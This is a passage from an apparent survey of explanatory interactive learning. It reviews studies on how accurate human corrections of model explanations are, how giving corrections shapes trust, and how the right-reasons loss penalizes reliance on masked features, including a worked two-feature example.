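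The paper's practical advice is therefore also about which cases to select. To confirm a suspected shortcut with a saliency map, the user should look at images that contain the shortcut and compute the map for the class the shortcut predicts. A more direct way to check a suspected hospital tag is to add it to other images and see whether the predictions change. But a user who has never thought of the tag cannot do either check. Random samples and grouped saliency maps can show the user examples of unknown shortcuts, though the user may still not recognize the problem.

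EluciDebug's users were better at spotting odd features, but they had a list of the classifier's words. A saliency map marks a region, and the viewer has to work out which property of that region matters.

### Telling the user what the model is unsure about

If people have trouble finding the problem in a display, a system could try to name it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tested this in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, using a robot arm that learns from demonstrations how to carry a mug across a table. People responded with new demonstrations instead of marking an explanation, so this isn't XIL in the narrow sense, but they examined whether a specific explanation leads to better corrections.

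The robot's learning algorithm assigns weights to four features: the mug's uprightness, its height above the table, and its distances from a laptop and from people. If a demonstrator passes the laptop at widely varying distances, the algorithm cannot determine whether the distance is unimportant or the demonstrator was concentrating on something else. Merker and colleagues call such a feature underspecified. Their method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations and compares this with the variation from simulated demonstrators who attend to the feature or ignore it. It then selects the most probable set of underspecified features and prompts the demonstrator for demonstrations that focus on them.

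Twelve people each taught the robot under three conditions. In one, they received only a request for a demonstration. In another, they first watched the robot carry out the task as it had learned it. In the third, they heard which feature the robot was uncertain about. The researchers chose this feature themselves and always named the correct one, so the study with people tested the explanation, not the method for detecting the feature. Each person gave three demonstrations on each of two tasks in every condition.

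| Condition | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Request only | −0.018 |
| Watching the robot first | −0.016 |
| Hearing the uncertain feature | +0.021 |

The reward measures how well the learned behaviour meets the four objectives, on a scale set by the best and worst paths in the test data. Naming the feature led to a significantly higher reward than either alternative, but the gain was only about 2% of the scale.

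Much of the advantage came from how the algorithm used the demonstrations. After naming a feature, it treated the new demonstrations as strong evidence about that feature and weak evidence about the others. Without this weighting, the result in the third condition fell to −0.017, about the same as in the other two. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The explanation may therefore have helped mainly by indicating what the person was attending to.

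Naming the feature also changed what people did. Participants who heard the feature overwhelmingly reported emphasizing it, while those who watched the robot often misidentified the problem. But the instruction was ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about its distance from the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance and others stayed as far away as possible. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce the workload that participants reported. Five people preferred hearing the feature, five preferred watching the robot first, and two preferred the plain request.

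Participants knew all four objectives from the start, and the robot could ask only about features on its list. This resembles the case where someone already suspects a shortcut. Such a system can draw someone's attention to a listed feature, such as the laptop, but not to a source tag that nobody has listed.

### Early rounds and unstable explanations

Early in training, the model has seen few examples and its explanations can be almost arbitrary. Correcting them may still provide useful information, but they can also draw the user's attention to irrelevant details. Teso and Kersting suggest showing explanations only after some initial rounds of ordinary labelling. They do not say how many rounds, and the right number presumably depends on how quickly the model improves.

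The other setting is how many times to run LIME on each case. With a single run, a user might mark a word as irrelevant that would not have appeared in the next run. Teso and Kersting's ten runs made the explanations substantially more stable, but at the speed Ross and colleagues measured, ten runs would take about 15 seconds per case. An interface would have to prepare the explanations in advance or keep the user waiting. Repetition reduces only random variation, so ten runs will still miss a feature that LIME consistently misses, as it did with the flower measurements in the tumour data.

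## How accurate users' corrections are

Simulated users supply perfect masks, but corrections from people contain errors. Teso and colleagues consider this unavoidable and point out that these errors can do more kinds of damage than wrong labels, because an explanation conveys more information. For example, a mask for a clothing picture can be wrong about the relevance of any of its 784 pixels, whereas a label can be wrong about only one fact.

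Corrections can go wrong in several ways:

- The user overlooks a fault, such as a bright corner in a saliency map, and confirms the explanation.
- The user sees the fault but marks it imprecisely, leaving out part of the grey patch or including part of the boot.
- The user accepts the model's suggestion, or adjusts it too little, because it is already on the screen.
- The user rejects a valid reason that looks odd.
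- Two users correct the same explanation differently.
- An edit improves the prediction the user is looking at and makes others worse.

### Moving a box onto a blurred face

Pesenti and colleagues measured the accuracy of corrections directly, in two online experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each containing one face and overlaid with a blue box. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, without a classifier, so they knew which ones were right. They told participants that each box marked the region that had led a classifier to detect the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to a better position.

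In the first experiment, 359 people each judged 40 images. The box was exactly right in 24 of them, overlapped a quarter of the correct position in eight, and missed it in the other eight. The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 images, separated by a five-second pause for what participants believed was a model update. The box was always the same size as the correct one, so the researchers could score each answer by the share of the correct area that the participant's final box covered.

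| Average overlap with the correct box | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2, second session |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Easy images | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Difficult images | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Model's box was right | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Model's box was wrong | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Pesenti and colleagues regard this as high-quality feedback. It looks less impressive when compared with the boxes people started with, which had an average overlap of 0.65 in the first experiment. Participants raised the average to 0.76 overall, but on difficult images they lowered it slightly, to 0.62. They greatly improved the wrong boxes but made many of the right ones worse. When a difficult image started with a perfectly placed box, the average overlap fell from 1 to 0.67. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they asked people to move the box if it could be "even slightly" better placed. In an XIL system,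 such moves would train the model to abandon a correct explanation.

The researchers also measured how far people followed the model's suggestion, using the overlap between the participant's final box and the model's. In the first experiment, someone who corrected every wrong box perfectly would still have an overlap of 0.125 with those boxes, because half of them were partly right. The average was 0.18. In the second session of the second experiment, which had more partly right boxes, perfect corrections would have given 0.19, and the average was 0.31. People's corrections therefore stayed somewhat closer to the model's wrong boxes than they should have, though most people clearly did not just accept those boxes.

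The main question was whether the order of right and wrong boxes affects corrections. In the first experiment, the share of right boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the rest. All groups saw the same images, and their average accuracy was almost identical (0.76, 0.76 and 0.75). The clearest effect was on difficult images with wrong boxes. Corrections by people who saw most of the errors early had an overlap of 0.19 with the model's box, compared with 0.24 in the other two groups, so early errors seem to have made people slightly less willing to follow the model.

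In the second experiment, the model's accuracy in the first session had no significant effect on how closely people followed it in the second session. This matters because a designer can counter order effects within a session by shuffling the images, but would need new users after each update to avoid effects that carried over between sessions.

The researchers did not retrain a model, so the value of the corrections for training is unknown. An overlap of 0.62 might be good enough for one training method and harmful with another. The task also left out much of the difficulty of XIL. Participants knew that every image contained a face and that the face was the relevant part, whereas a user looking at a diseased leaf or an X-ray first has to decide which features are relevant. Participants also didn't have to discover a shortcut and couldn't draw a mask that was too large or too small.

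### When early impressions matter more

Pesenti and colleagues ran their experiments partly in response to *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), which had found stronger order effects. In that study, students used a search tool for 30 cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff followed a set of policies, such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". The tool used a real model to find activities such as cutting a carrot on a particular board. Four policies involved objects that the model recognized well, four involved objects that it often got wrong, and one served as an attention check. Some participants started with the policies that exposed the model's strengths, and others with those that exposed its weaknesses.

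Among the 110 people in the analysis, those who saw the strengths first gave significantly more wrong answers about the policies. Nourani and colleagues attribute this to people relying too much on the tool. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how well the model recognized the objects it was good at.

Half of the participants also saw explanations, such as the video segments behind each result and the model's confidence in each object it detected. The explanations did not significantly reduce errors. When participants predicted whether the model would match an image to a search, both groups were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the group with explanations was more confident. This suggests that XIL users may correct a model confidently without understanding it much better.

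The two studies differ in ways that could account for the results. Participants in the kitchen study chose their own searches and which videos to watch, so the researchers controlled the order of the policies but not exactly what people saw. These participants also could not correct the model, and their errors were wrong answers about the kitchen rather than misplaced marks on an explanation. They had to watch videos to check the tool's answer, which made accepting it tempting, whereas participants in the face experiments could check a box by looking at the picture. Reliance on the model may therefore be a bigger problem in XIL tasks where explanations take work to check, as they might with a long document or a medical scan, though neither study tested this.

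### Edits that improve only the visible score

A user can also make reasonable corrections that fail to improve the model. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) studied people who decided which words a classifier should use to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The researchers call a decision local if the user makes it without considering all the available information, for example by reacting only to one word and the latest accuracy score.

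In the main experiment, 25 people with some machine-learning training each worked with a classifier trained on 400 reviews. The classifier used about 6,460 words and short phrases, and participants judged the 56 most informative ones in turn. For each, they saw ten examples of its use and the classifier's F1 scores with and without it. If they called it irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the classifier. The scores for every decision came from the same development set of 100 reviews. The researchers kept another 2,500 reviews for a final test.

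On average, participants removed 28 words. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test set. The drop was not statistically significant, so the experiment shows no average benefit from the edits but does not establish that they did harm. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two results to overfitting. When each score is based on only 100 reviews, a handful of them can make a word look useful or harmful, and someone who makes 56 decisions with the same reviews can fit the classifier to peculiarities of those reviews.

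In a preliminary experiment, 100 online workers judged words alongside invented scores, and a word's emotional strength influenced their choices about three times as much as the score did. The trained participants weighed the two in a similar way. Only about 14 of the 28 words they removed were ones the score suggested removing. Both groups took longer when the score contradicted their sense of a word, and a program could use this delay as a sign that the user needs more information.

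Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations to see whether another strategy would work better. The simulated users accepted edits according to word meaning, the score or a mixture of the two. They could delete words, replace them with phrases or focus on fixing individual misclassified documents. None of these choices reliably improved the classifier overall. Edits helped slightly on average with 500 labelled examples, but made the classifier slightly worse with 5,000.

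This fits the EluciDebug experiment, where training on many labels and all the words gave better results than editing words. But EluciDebug's users saw why the classifier made each prediction, while Wu and colleagues' participants saw only scores and examples. Another difference is that the film-review classifier applied every deletion. Wu and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other tasks or to systems that give better explanations.

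Showing users the wider effects of an edit may help. *Orbit* (2024) presents a tool for designing ranking systems with several objectives, and the tool shows both individual examples and aggregate results for this reason. But aggregate results can also mislead if they always come from the same small development set, as they did in the film-review experiment, so the final check needs data the user has not been working with.

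### Valid reasons that look wrong

Some features are useful even though people would not expect them to be. The word "problems", for example, may occur mostly in positive film or product reviews, perhaps because satisfied customers write that they had none. *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024) tested how people judge such words. Without help, participants identified the sentiment that a word predicted only 50% of the time, and only 25% also recognized that the classifier should treat the word as strong evidence. Neither result was better than guessing. The researchers deliberately chose unintuitive words, so these figures do not show how well people judge words in general.

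Participants did much better when the interface showed how often a word appeared in positive and negative examples. Showing users these counts might therefore reduce mistaken deletions. However, a shortcut such as "Posting" in the atheism newsgroup also has counts that make it look worth keeping.

Showing training statistics can also make the user's feedback less informative. Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2017) call this problem double use of data in *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction*. Suppose a word appears in five positive reviews by chance, and the learning algorithm has already counted those reviews. If the user sees the pattern and reports that the word indicates a positive review, the algorithm counts the same evidence again as human knowledge. They correct for this with a statistical model of the user, which assumes simple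 rational behaviour and estimates what the user actually knows. In a study with 48 people who judged the relevance of words for sentiment analysis, the correction improved the predictions.

### Agreement between people

When several people mark the same explanation, their agreement gives some indication of how reliable the marks are, but people can disagree without making a mistake. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) reproduces the instructions from earlier projects that collected reasons for labels. In one project, annotators explaining how two sentences were related were encouraged to mention every element that contributed to the relation, but the researchers accepted explanations that mentioned at least one. Two annotators could therefore choose entirely different words and both be correct. In another project, researchers added a second round of annotation to evaluate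 the reasons from the first, because some might be unsatisfactory.

A partial list of good reasons can still help a reader understand a label, but if a program treats everything outside that list as irrelevant, it will train the model to ignore evidence that the annotator did not mention. This is another reason to ask users which parts of an explanation are wrong, as Teso and Kersting do.

Expertise seems to make people's corrections more consistent, but not necessarily better. In the film-review experiments, participants with machine-learning training balanced word meaning and scores similarly, while the online workers varied more. Yet the trained group's edits did not improve the classifier on average. Their expertise was in machine learning rather than film, though judging film reviews takes little subject knowledge. Where subject knowledge is necessary, experts may share a gap in it,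 as plant physiologists do with leaves in the early stages of disease.

Combining several people's marks works best when their mistakes are independent. If each of three people has a 20% chance of marking a pixel wrongly, a majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time, and with five people, about 6% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the saliency map misleads everyone into the same mistake. Having people mark the image before they see the map would reduce its influence, but they would no longer be responding to the model's explanation.

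### Training with unreliable corrections

How much corrections help depends partly on how the learning algorithm uses them. Wu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people supplemented labelled documents by naming words that indicate a category. Words from ordinary users improved the classifiers less than ideal words selected with a statistical measure. Some algorithms that used the words did worse than algorithms that ignored them. A method that works well with simulated users may therefore do worse with real users than a method that ignores their corrections.

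A simple defence against wrong corrections is to give each one less weight, so that strong evidence in the data can override it. Wu and colleagues recommend treating edits as uncertain observations, or suggestions, instead of commands. This conflicts with EluciDebug's principle of always honouring the user's edits. A lower weight also weakens good corrections. A program could vary the weights, for example by giving more weight to corrections of easy images, but it would need a way to identify the difficult ones. Pesenti and colleagues used separate pilot studies to do this.

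RES, a training method for image models from 2022, allows for particular kinds of error. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses RES in a correction tool called DeepFuse, lists its three assumptions about the regions that people mark:

- The boundary may be inexact. Someone who outlines a bird quickly will cut off some feathers and include some sky.
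- The region may be incomplete, so an unmarked part is not necessarily irrelevant.
- The marks and the model's explanation may have different forms. A person's outline gives every pixel a value of 0 or 1, but a saliency map fades gradually from strong to weak.

A training objective that required an exact match would penalize the model for all three differences, even when it was relying on the right object. RES combines the usual prediction loss with an explanation loss designed to tolerate these differences. According to the DeepFuse paper, RES used human outlines more effectively than two earlier methods in benchmark tests and was robust to these kinds of noise. However, tolerating imprecise outlines does not help when the person has marked the wrong object.

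For images annotated by several people, *DUE* (2024) mentions a later method, MAGI, which uses a generative model to learn from multiple noisy and incomplete annotations. This avoids choosing one person's annotations before training, but it still depends on the annotators not sharing the same misconception.

### How much damage a mistaken teacher can do

Theorists have studied the effect of mistaken corrections in a simpler setting called discriminative feature feedback. The learner predicts a label for a new example and justifies it by pointing to an earlier example with that label. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and names a feature that distinguishes the two examples. For instance, if the learner calls a horse a zebra and points to an earlier zebra, the teacher replies that the new animal is a horse because it has no stripes.

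In this setting, unlike in XIL, the teacher responds only to wrong predictions, so a learner that is right for the wrong reasons receives no correction. Because the theory counts wrong predictions, it cannot show whether the learner still relies on a shortcut. It does show how quickly the benefit of explanations can shrink when some of them are wrong.

In *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) assume that the examples fall into m groups. All examples in a group share a label, and any two groups with different labels can be separated by a single feature. With a perfect teacher, an earlier algorithm makes at most about m² mistakes, however many features there are. Dasgupta and Sabato then allow up to k exceptions, examples whose labels do not fit their group and for which the teacher may name a misleading feature. An exception can be a teacher's error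 or an unusual case such as a platypus.

Dasgupta and Sabato show that treating each exception as correct, and adding groups to accommodate it, can turn a single group into more groups than there are features. This makes the limit on mistakes useless when there are very many features.

Their algorithm, RobustDFF, waits for repeated evidence instead. It builds a rule around an earlier example, such as the zebra, and counts how often the teacher names each feature when that rule gives a wrong prediction. Suppose at most s exceptions can lead the teacher to name the same feature against the same example. Once the teacher has named "no stripes" more than s times, at least one of those responses must be genuine, and the algorithm adds the condition to the rule. The algorithm can still create a rule around an exception, but it deletes rules that accumulate too many features. Dasgupta and Sabato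 prove that it never deletes a rule built around an ordinary example. The total number of mistakes is at most

(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

With ten groups and no exceptions, the limit is 110 mistakes. With ten exceptions, it rises to 600 if no two of them support the same misleading feature (s = 1), and to 2,220 if all ten might (s = 10). These are worst-case limits, and a typical session could go much better, but they suggest that ten unrelated slips do less damage than one misconception that the teacher repeats ten times.

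With s fixed, the limit eventually grows with the square of the number of exceptions, k, because k appears twice in this formula. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) reduced this to linear growth in k.

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, dropped the assumption about groups and studied teachers of any kind. Let d be the largest number of mistakes that the best algorithm can make when the teacher is always consistent. If that algorithm makes d + 1 mistakes, the teacher must have deviated at least once, so the learner discards what it has learned and starts again. If the teacher deviates at most k times, the learner restarts at most k times, after d + 1 mistakes each time, and makes up to d more mistakes in the final run. The total is at most k(d + 1) + d, or (k + 1)d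 + k. If d is 10, five deviations raise the limit from 10 mistakes to 65.

Bar Oz and colleagues prove that in some tasks no algorithm can do much better than one that starts again. In the tasks they construct, every algorithm can be forced to make at least (k + 1)d − k − 2 mistakes, or 53 in this example. The teacher's features in these tasks are like parts of a secret code, which are uninformative until the learner has collected d of them for the same earlier example. If that example had a wrong label, all d parts are useless, and the learner can detect this only after making d mistakes.

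Learning from labels alone can be less sensitive to errors. If the mistake limit without errors is also d, then k wrong labels add only about k + √(kd) mistakes, up to constant factors. But when explanations are correct, they can lead to far fewer mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues describe a task in which the label depends on one unknown position in an endless string of zeros and ones. A learner given only labels can keep making mistakes forever, but feature feedback limits it to at most one because the teacher's first correction identifies the position.

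How much a teacher's errors hurt learning depends on the task. For examples that fall into m groups, Sabato's algorithm makes on the order of m² + mk mistakes, which is better than restarting after every d + 1 mistakes. Bar Oz and colleagues leave open which properties of a task make it tolerant of a teacher's errors.

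## How giving corrections changes users' trust

Reviewing and correcting a model affects how much the user trusts it. Users who trust a model too much may confirm its faults, while those who trust it too little may reject valid reasons or stop using it. Teso and Kersting proposed XIL partly to help users judge how much to trust a model.

### Watching a model learn

Teso and Kersting tested the effect of explanations on trust with 17 students from an introductory deep learning course. The students watched a model learn to classify black-and-white images of three by three pixels. They knew that an image was positive if both top corners were white. Each of the three sessions showed the same five images with the same predictions and labels. The first three predictions were wrong and the last two were right. Only the explanations, which highlighted the two pixels that most influenced the model's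 predictions, differed between sessions.

| Students who answered yes | No explanations | Explanations settled on the right rule | Explanations did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model learn to classify correctly? | 65% | 77% | 29% |
| Did it learn the right rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

When the explanations never reached the right rule, students doubted the model's predictions as well as its reasons, although the predictions were the same in every session. Fewer students then wanted to check more images, which Teso and Kersting interpret as confident distrust. The sample was small, so the rise from 35% to 65% was a difference of only five people.

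Schramowski and colleagues redesigned the study for 106 people and randomly assigned each to a single condition. Over 30 images, the model's accuracy rose in three stages from 50% to 100%. One group saw no explanations. A second group saw explanations that highlighted the two top corners from the sixth image onwards. A third saw explanations that highlighted the wrong pair of pixels from the twelfth image onwards, so this model ended up classifying images correctly for the wrong reasons.

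After each stage, participants rated their trust that the model had learned the correct rule. By the last stage, these ratings had risen significantly in the first two groups but not in the group with wrong explanations. That group also scored lower than both others on a general questionnaire about trust in automation. The first two groups did not differ significantly on the questionnaire, so correct explanations did not clearly increase overall trust. The clearest effect was that participants withheld trust from a model with perfect predictions but a wrong rule.

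XIL depends on this reaction, but these participants knew the rule and had only nine pixels to check. Finding an unknown shortcut in a photograph is much harder, and people often failed to do so in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments.

### Explanations in a live training session

Both of these studies simulated the model's learning, but *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020) used a real model that retrained after every answer. Thirty-six online workers judged whether people described in census records earned more than $80,000 a year. Twelve only gave labels, twelve also saw the model's prediction, and twelve saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five most influential features. Each person taught an early model, which started with two labelled examples, and a late one, which had already learned from 200 more.

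With explanations, average trust was 2.42 out of 5 for the early model and 2.99 for the late one. Among people who only gave labels, it was about 3 for both. Compared with labelling alone, explanations therefore lowered trust in the early model but did not raise it in the late one. The early model deserved less trust, since its accuracy was about 64% at the end of the session, compared with 80% for the late model.

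The explanations also helped people who knew the task well choose labels, but made people who knew it less well more likely to accept wrong predictions. Each group had only 12 people before it was split by knowledge, so this result needs repeating. Still, it suggests that people who report low trust in a model may follow its mistakes anyway.

Participants also left 258 comments on the explanations. Almost half were too vague to use, but in 81 of them participants asked to change a feature's weight, and in another 28 they asked to add a feature, remove one or reverse its effect. Marking parts of an explanation as irrelevant would cover only some of these requests. Some participants kept trying to adjust the same feature's weight from one example to the next, even though the model was learning only from their labels.

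People may react differently to a fault when they have no way to correct it. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) studied explanations with and without a way to give feedback. The paper warns that explanations can undermine trust or encourage people to rely too much on a model, and it investigated whether seeing a model's flaws makes people want to fix them. Teso and Kersting's students could only watch as the model settled on a wrong rule, which may explain some of their distrust. If so, letting people correct the model should reduce that distrust.

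### Correcting boxes around faces

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) expected that users who gave corrections would trust the model more if it then improved and less if it didn't. Similarly, research on human teams had found that people trusted leaders who considered their input and lost trust in those who ignored it.

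The experiment's analysis covered 153 online workers who reviewed the output of a supposed face detector in three rounds of 30 images. One group only said whether each result was correct. The other group also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, and the researchers told them the model would update between rounds. A 45-second pause made this believable, but the researchers had prepared all the boxes in advance. Every participant saw 18 wrong results, arranged so that accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%.

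People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy and reported less trust in it than people who did not. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, this happened whether accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. The effects were modest, accounting for roughly 4% of the variation in the accuracy estimates and 5% of the variation in trust. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of how much the model had changed.

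Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that users remember errors more easily when they have to correct them, because confirming a correct result was quick, whereas correcting a wrong one took time and effort. But the group that made corrections also believed that the model was learning from them, so its continued mistakes might have disappointed them even if they had not had to draw any boxes.

The same researchers separated these two factors in a follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026). Its first experiment used the face task again, with accuracy fixed at 80%, and analysed data from 107 people. Some corrected boxes and others only judged results, and the researchers told some people in each group that the model was updating. Telling them this made no significant difference to perceived accuracy, perceived change or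 trust. However, people who corrected boxes judged the model's change over time more negatively than those who only judged results.

In the abstract, Honeycutt and colleagues write that correcting this kind of output lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. In 2020, the differences in both were statistically significant, while the difference in perceived change was not. But in the new experiment, only the difference in perceived change was significant, and only narrowly, with a test statistic of 3.95 against a usual threshold of about 3.93 for a sample of this size. The statistic for perceived accuracy was 3.71.

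The new experiment also reuses the 2020 data for two of its four groups, so it is not an independent replication. Together, the two studies suggest that correcting obvious errors makes people somewhat more negative about a model, but their results differ on which opinions are affected.

### Correcting lists of words

The other two experiments in the 2026 paper used a classifier that sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks. For each passage, it displayed the five words that contributed most to its prediction. One group reviewed the results with no suggestion that the model would learn from their reviews. A second group corrected the predictions and rated the words, and a third also edited the list of words. The researchers told the second and third groups about updates to the model but never made any, and accuracy again stayed at 80%.

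The analyses covered 144 online workers in one experiment and 94 computer science students in the other. Editing the words had no significant effect on trust, estimated accuracy or how relevant people found the words. But all three groups thought the classifier had become more accurate. The online workers all saw the passages in the same order, so the later ones might have made the classifier look better. When the researchers varied the order for the students, the apparent improvement was smaller but persisted.

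Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast with the face task to subjectivity. A face is either inside a box or not, so drawing a new box corrects a clear mistake. But people can reasonably disagree about which five words are most relevant, so editing the list may feel more like teaching the model to think as they do.

The experiments don't establish that subjectivity explains the difference. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity directly, and that the text task included explanations while the face task showed only the model's output. The text task also took longer, at 19 to 24 minutes compared with 11, even though it had half as many items. The effort of correcting was probably distributed differently too, because people in the face task had boxes to fix only when the model was wrong, while people in the text task could also edit the words behind a correct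 prediction. If corrections lower trust by making errors memorable, spreading the work over all the passages would weaken the effect even if the two tasks were equally subjective.

Subjectivity also cannot fully explain why people thought the classifier was improving, because this happened even in the group that gave it no feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people may have adjusted their ideas to match the classifier's reasoning as they saw more of it. This would be a problem for XIL, because a user who gets used to bad reasons may stop correcting them. The researchers had reversed the meaning of three words, so that "hardware", for example, counted as evidence for history, but the students still rated the displayed words as more relevant in the last round than in the first.

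A better test would use the same passages and editing tool for everyone and vary only whether the words have an agreed right answer. For XIL, it should also include correct predictions with wrong explanations. Marking a grey patch has a clear right answer, as correcting a face box does, but the model's prediction may already be right, in which case the user is not fixing a visible failure. The experiments required feedback on every item, and people who can choose when to correct a model may react differently.

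### What to tell users about updates

In the 2026 face experiment, telling people that the model was updating did not measurably increase their trust, so designers have little reason to expect an announcement alone to help. Users also need more than their own impressions to judge progress. With accuracy constant at 80%, people thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better. In the 2020 study, the models used none of the corrections, yet people whose model became more accurate were more confident that it had used theirs properly than people whose model's accuracy stayed the same.

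A designer should tell users when the next update will happen and afterwards show them what changed. The most useful figure is accuracy before and after the update on a random set of cases that nobody has corrected. Cases that a selection rule picks for review are a poor substitute. The program should also show new explanations for some of the corrected examples, including any that still highlight the part the user marked. It should not tell users that the model has "learned" a correction, since retraining may not have the intended effect. If the program is only storing corrections for later use, it should tell users this before they start.

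Honeycutt and colleagues advise designers to present feedback as a way to influence the model, not just to collect corrections. This might make the work more satisfying, but a better opinion of the model is only desirable if the model deserves it. Their 2020 paper suggests alerting users when they spend disproportionate time on one kind of output, which is aimed more directly at helping them judge the model accurately. For example, after someone has corrected ten boxes, the program could show how many other boxes were right.

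## Penalizing wrong reasons during training

After users mark what is wrong with an explanation, a program must use their marks to change the model. Training a neural network means searching for weights that minimize a single number, the loss. Ross and colleagues add their right-reasons loss to this number, so that the search favours weights that make predictions depend little on the masked parts of the input.

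### The loss, term by term

The full loss is

cross-entropy + λ × right-reasons loss + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

Cross-entropy measures how wrong the model's answers are. For each training example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label. It is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls.

The right-reasons loss measures wrong reasons. For each example, the program adds up the logarithms of the probabilities of all the classes and takes the derivative of this sum with respect to every input value. It multiplies each derivative by the mask (1 for irrelevant parts, 0 elsewhere), squares the results and adds them up. In symbols, with A for the mask, x for the input and ŷ for the predicted probabilities, example n contributes

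sum over inputs d of (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd [sum over classes k of log ŷ_nk])²

Weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, is a standard guard against overfitting and does not depend on the user's corrections. Ross and colleagues set its coefficient, λ₂, to 0.0001.

An example that nobody has corrected has a mask of zeros and adds nothing to the right-reasons loss, so a program can train on corrected and uncorrected examples together. The penalty discourages the model from using a masked part but does not forbid it, because a person's mask may be imprecise. It shrinks gradients in irrelevant places instead of enlarging them in relevant ones. Ross and colleagues chose this approach because even relevant gradients should often be small when the model is far from changing its answer, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

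### A model with two features

A model with two input features, weights w1 and w2, and no other parameters is small enough to work out by hand. It gives class 1 the probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w1x1 + w2x2)) and class 0 the probability 1 − p. A user has masked the second feature, and the training example (1, 1) belongs to class 1.

The sum of the log-probabilities is log p + log(1 − p). When x2 increases slightly, the first logarithm changes at the rate w2(1 − p) and the second at the rate −w2p. The derivative of the sum is therefore w2(1 − 2p), and the penalty is

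w2² × (1 − 2p)²

The table compares a model that relies mostly on the masked feature with one that relies mostly on the other.

| | Weights (1, 3) | Weights (3, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 0.982 | 0.971 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Penalty before multiplying by λ | 8.36 | 0.22 |
| Total with λ = 0.01 | 0.102 | 0.032 |

Labels alone favour the shortcut model, whose cross-entropy is lower by 0.0116. But its penalty is higher by 8.14, so any λ above 0.0116 / 8.14, or about 0.0014, reverses the preference. (The table leaves out weight decay, which is too small to matter here.)

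Summing the log-probabilities of both classes makes the penalty much larger when the model is confident. The gradient of p would give the shortcut model a penalty of only 0.003, and the gradient of log p alone would give about the same, because p barely changes when it is close to 1. Shortcuts often produce confident predictions, so a penalty that shrank as confidence rose would be weakest where users need it most. Ross and colleagues report that log-probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class.

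The formula doesn't penalize reliance on x2 when p = 0.5, however large w2 is, because 1 − 2p is zero. At that point, increasing x2 raises log p at the same rate as it lowers log(1 − p). With weights (−3, 3), for example, the two features cancel out on the input (1, 1), so the penalty is zero, yet changing x2 from 1 to 0 would lower p from 0.5 to about 0.05. With more classes, the penalty is zero when all of them have equal probability.

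Cross-entropy usually limits this problem. It is 0.69 when the model gives both classes equal probability, so training pushes the model away from even odds, and other examples with the same mask are likely to incur a penalty for the large weight. But when λ is very large, training can reduce the loss by moving every prediction toward even odds.

### Choosing λ

If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, choosing λ by validation accuracy favours a value too small to remove it. Ross and colleagues instead recommend increasing λ until the penalty, multiplied by λ, is about as large as the cross-entropy. In their test, being off by a factor of ten did not affect accuracy much. They used a λ of 1,000 in most experiments.

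The plot behind this advice compares the initial sizes of the two terms, but the λ that balances them depends on when they are compared. In the two-feature example, the terms balance at a λ of about 0.002 for the trained shortcut model. An untrained model with both weights at 0.1 gives the classes nearly equal probabilities, so its penalty is tiny and the terms balance at a λ of about 6,000. A value that suits one network or stage of training may therefore be useless in another.

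If λ is too small, the network keeps using the shortcut, and there may be no clear point at which it stops. Ross and colleagues studied this with five-by-five-pixel colour pictures. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Either rule was enough to classify every picture, and networks trained normally always learned the corner rule. When the researchers masked the corners, the networks switched to the other rule, but over a wide range of settings they used a mixture of both.

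The number of masks mattered, as did λ. Switching rules took about 1,000 masked pictures, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every small batch of training examples included some with masks. Batching examples this way is an easy improvement for an XIL system with few corrections, because it requires no extra work from the user.

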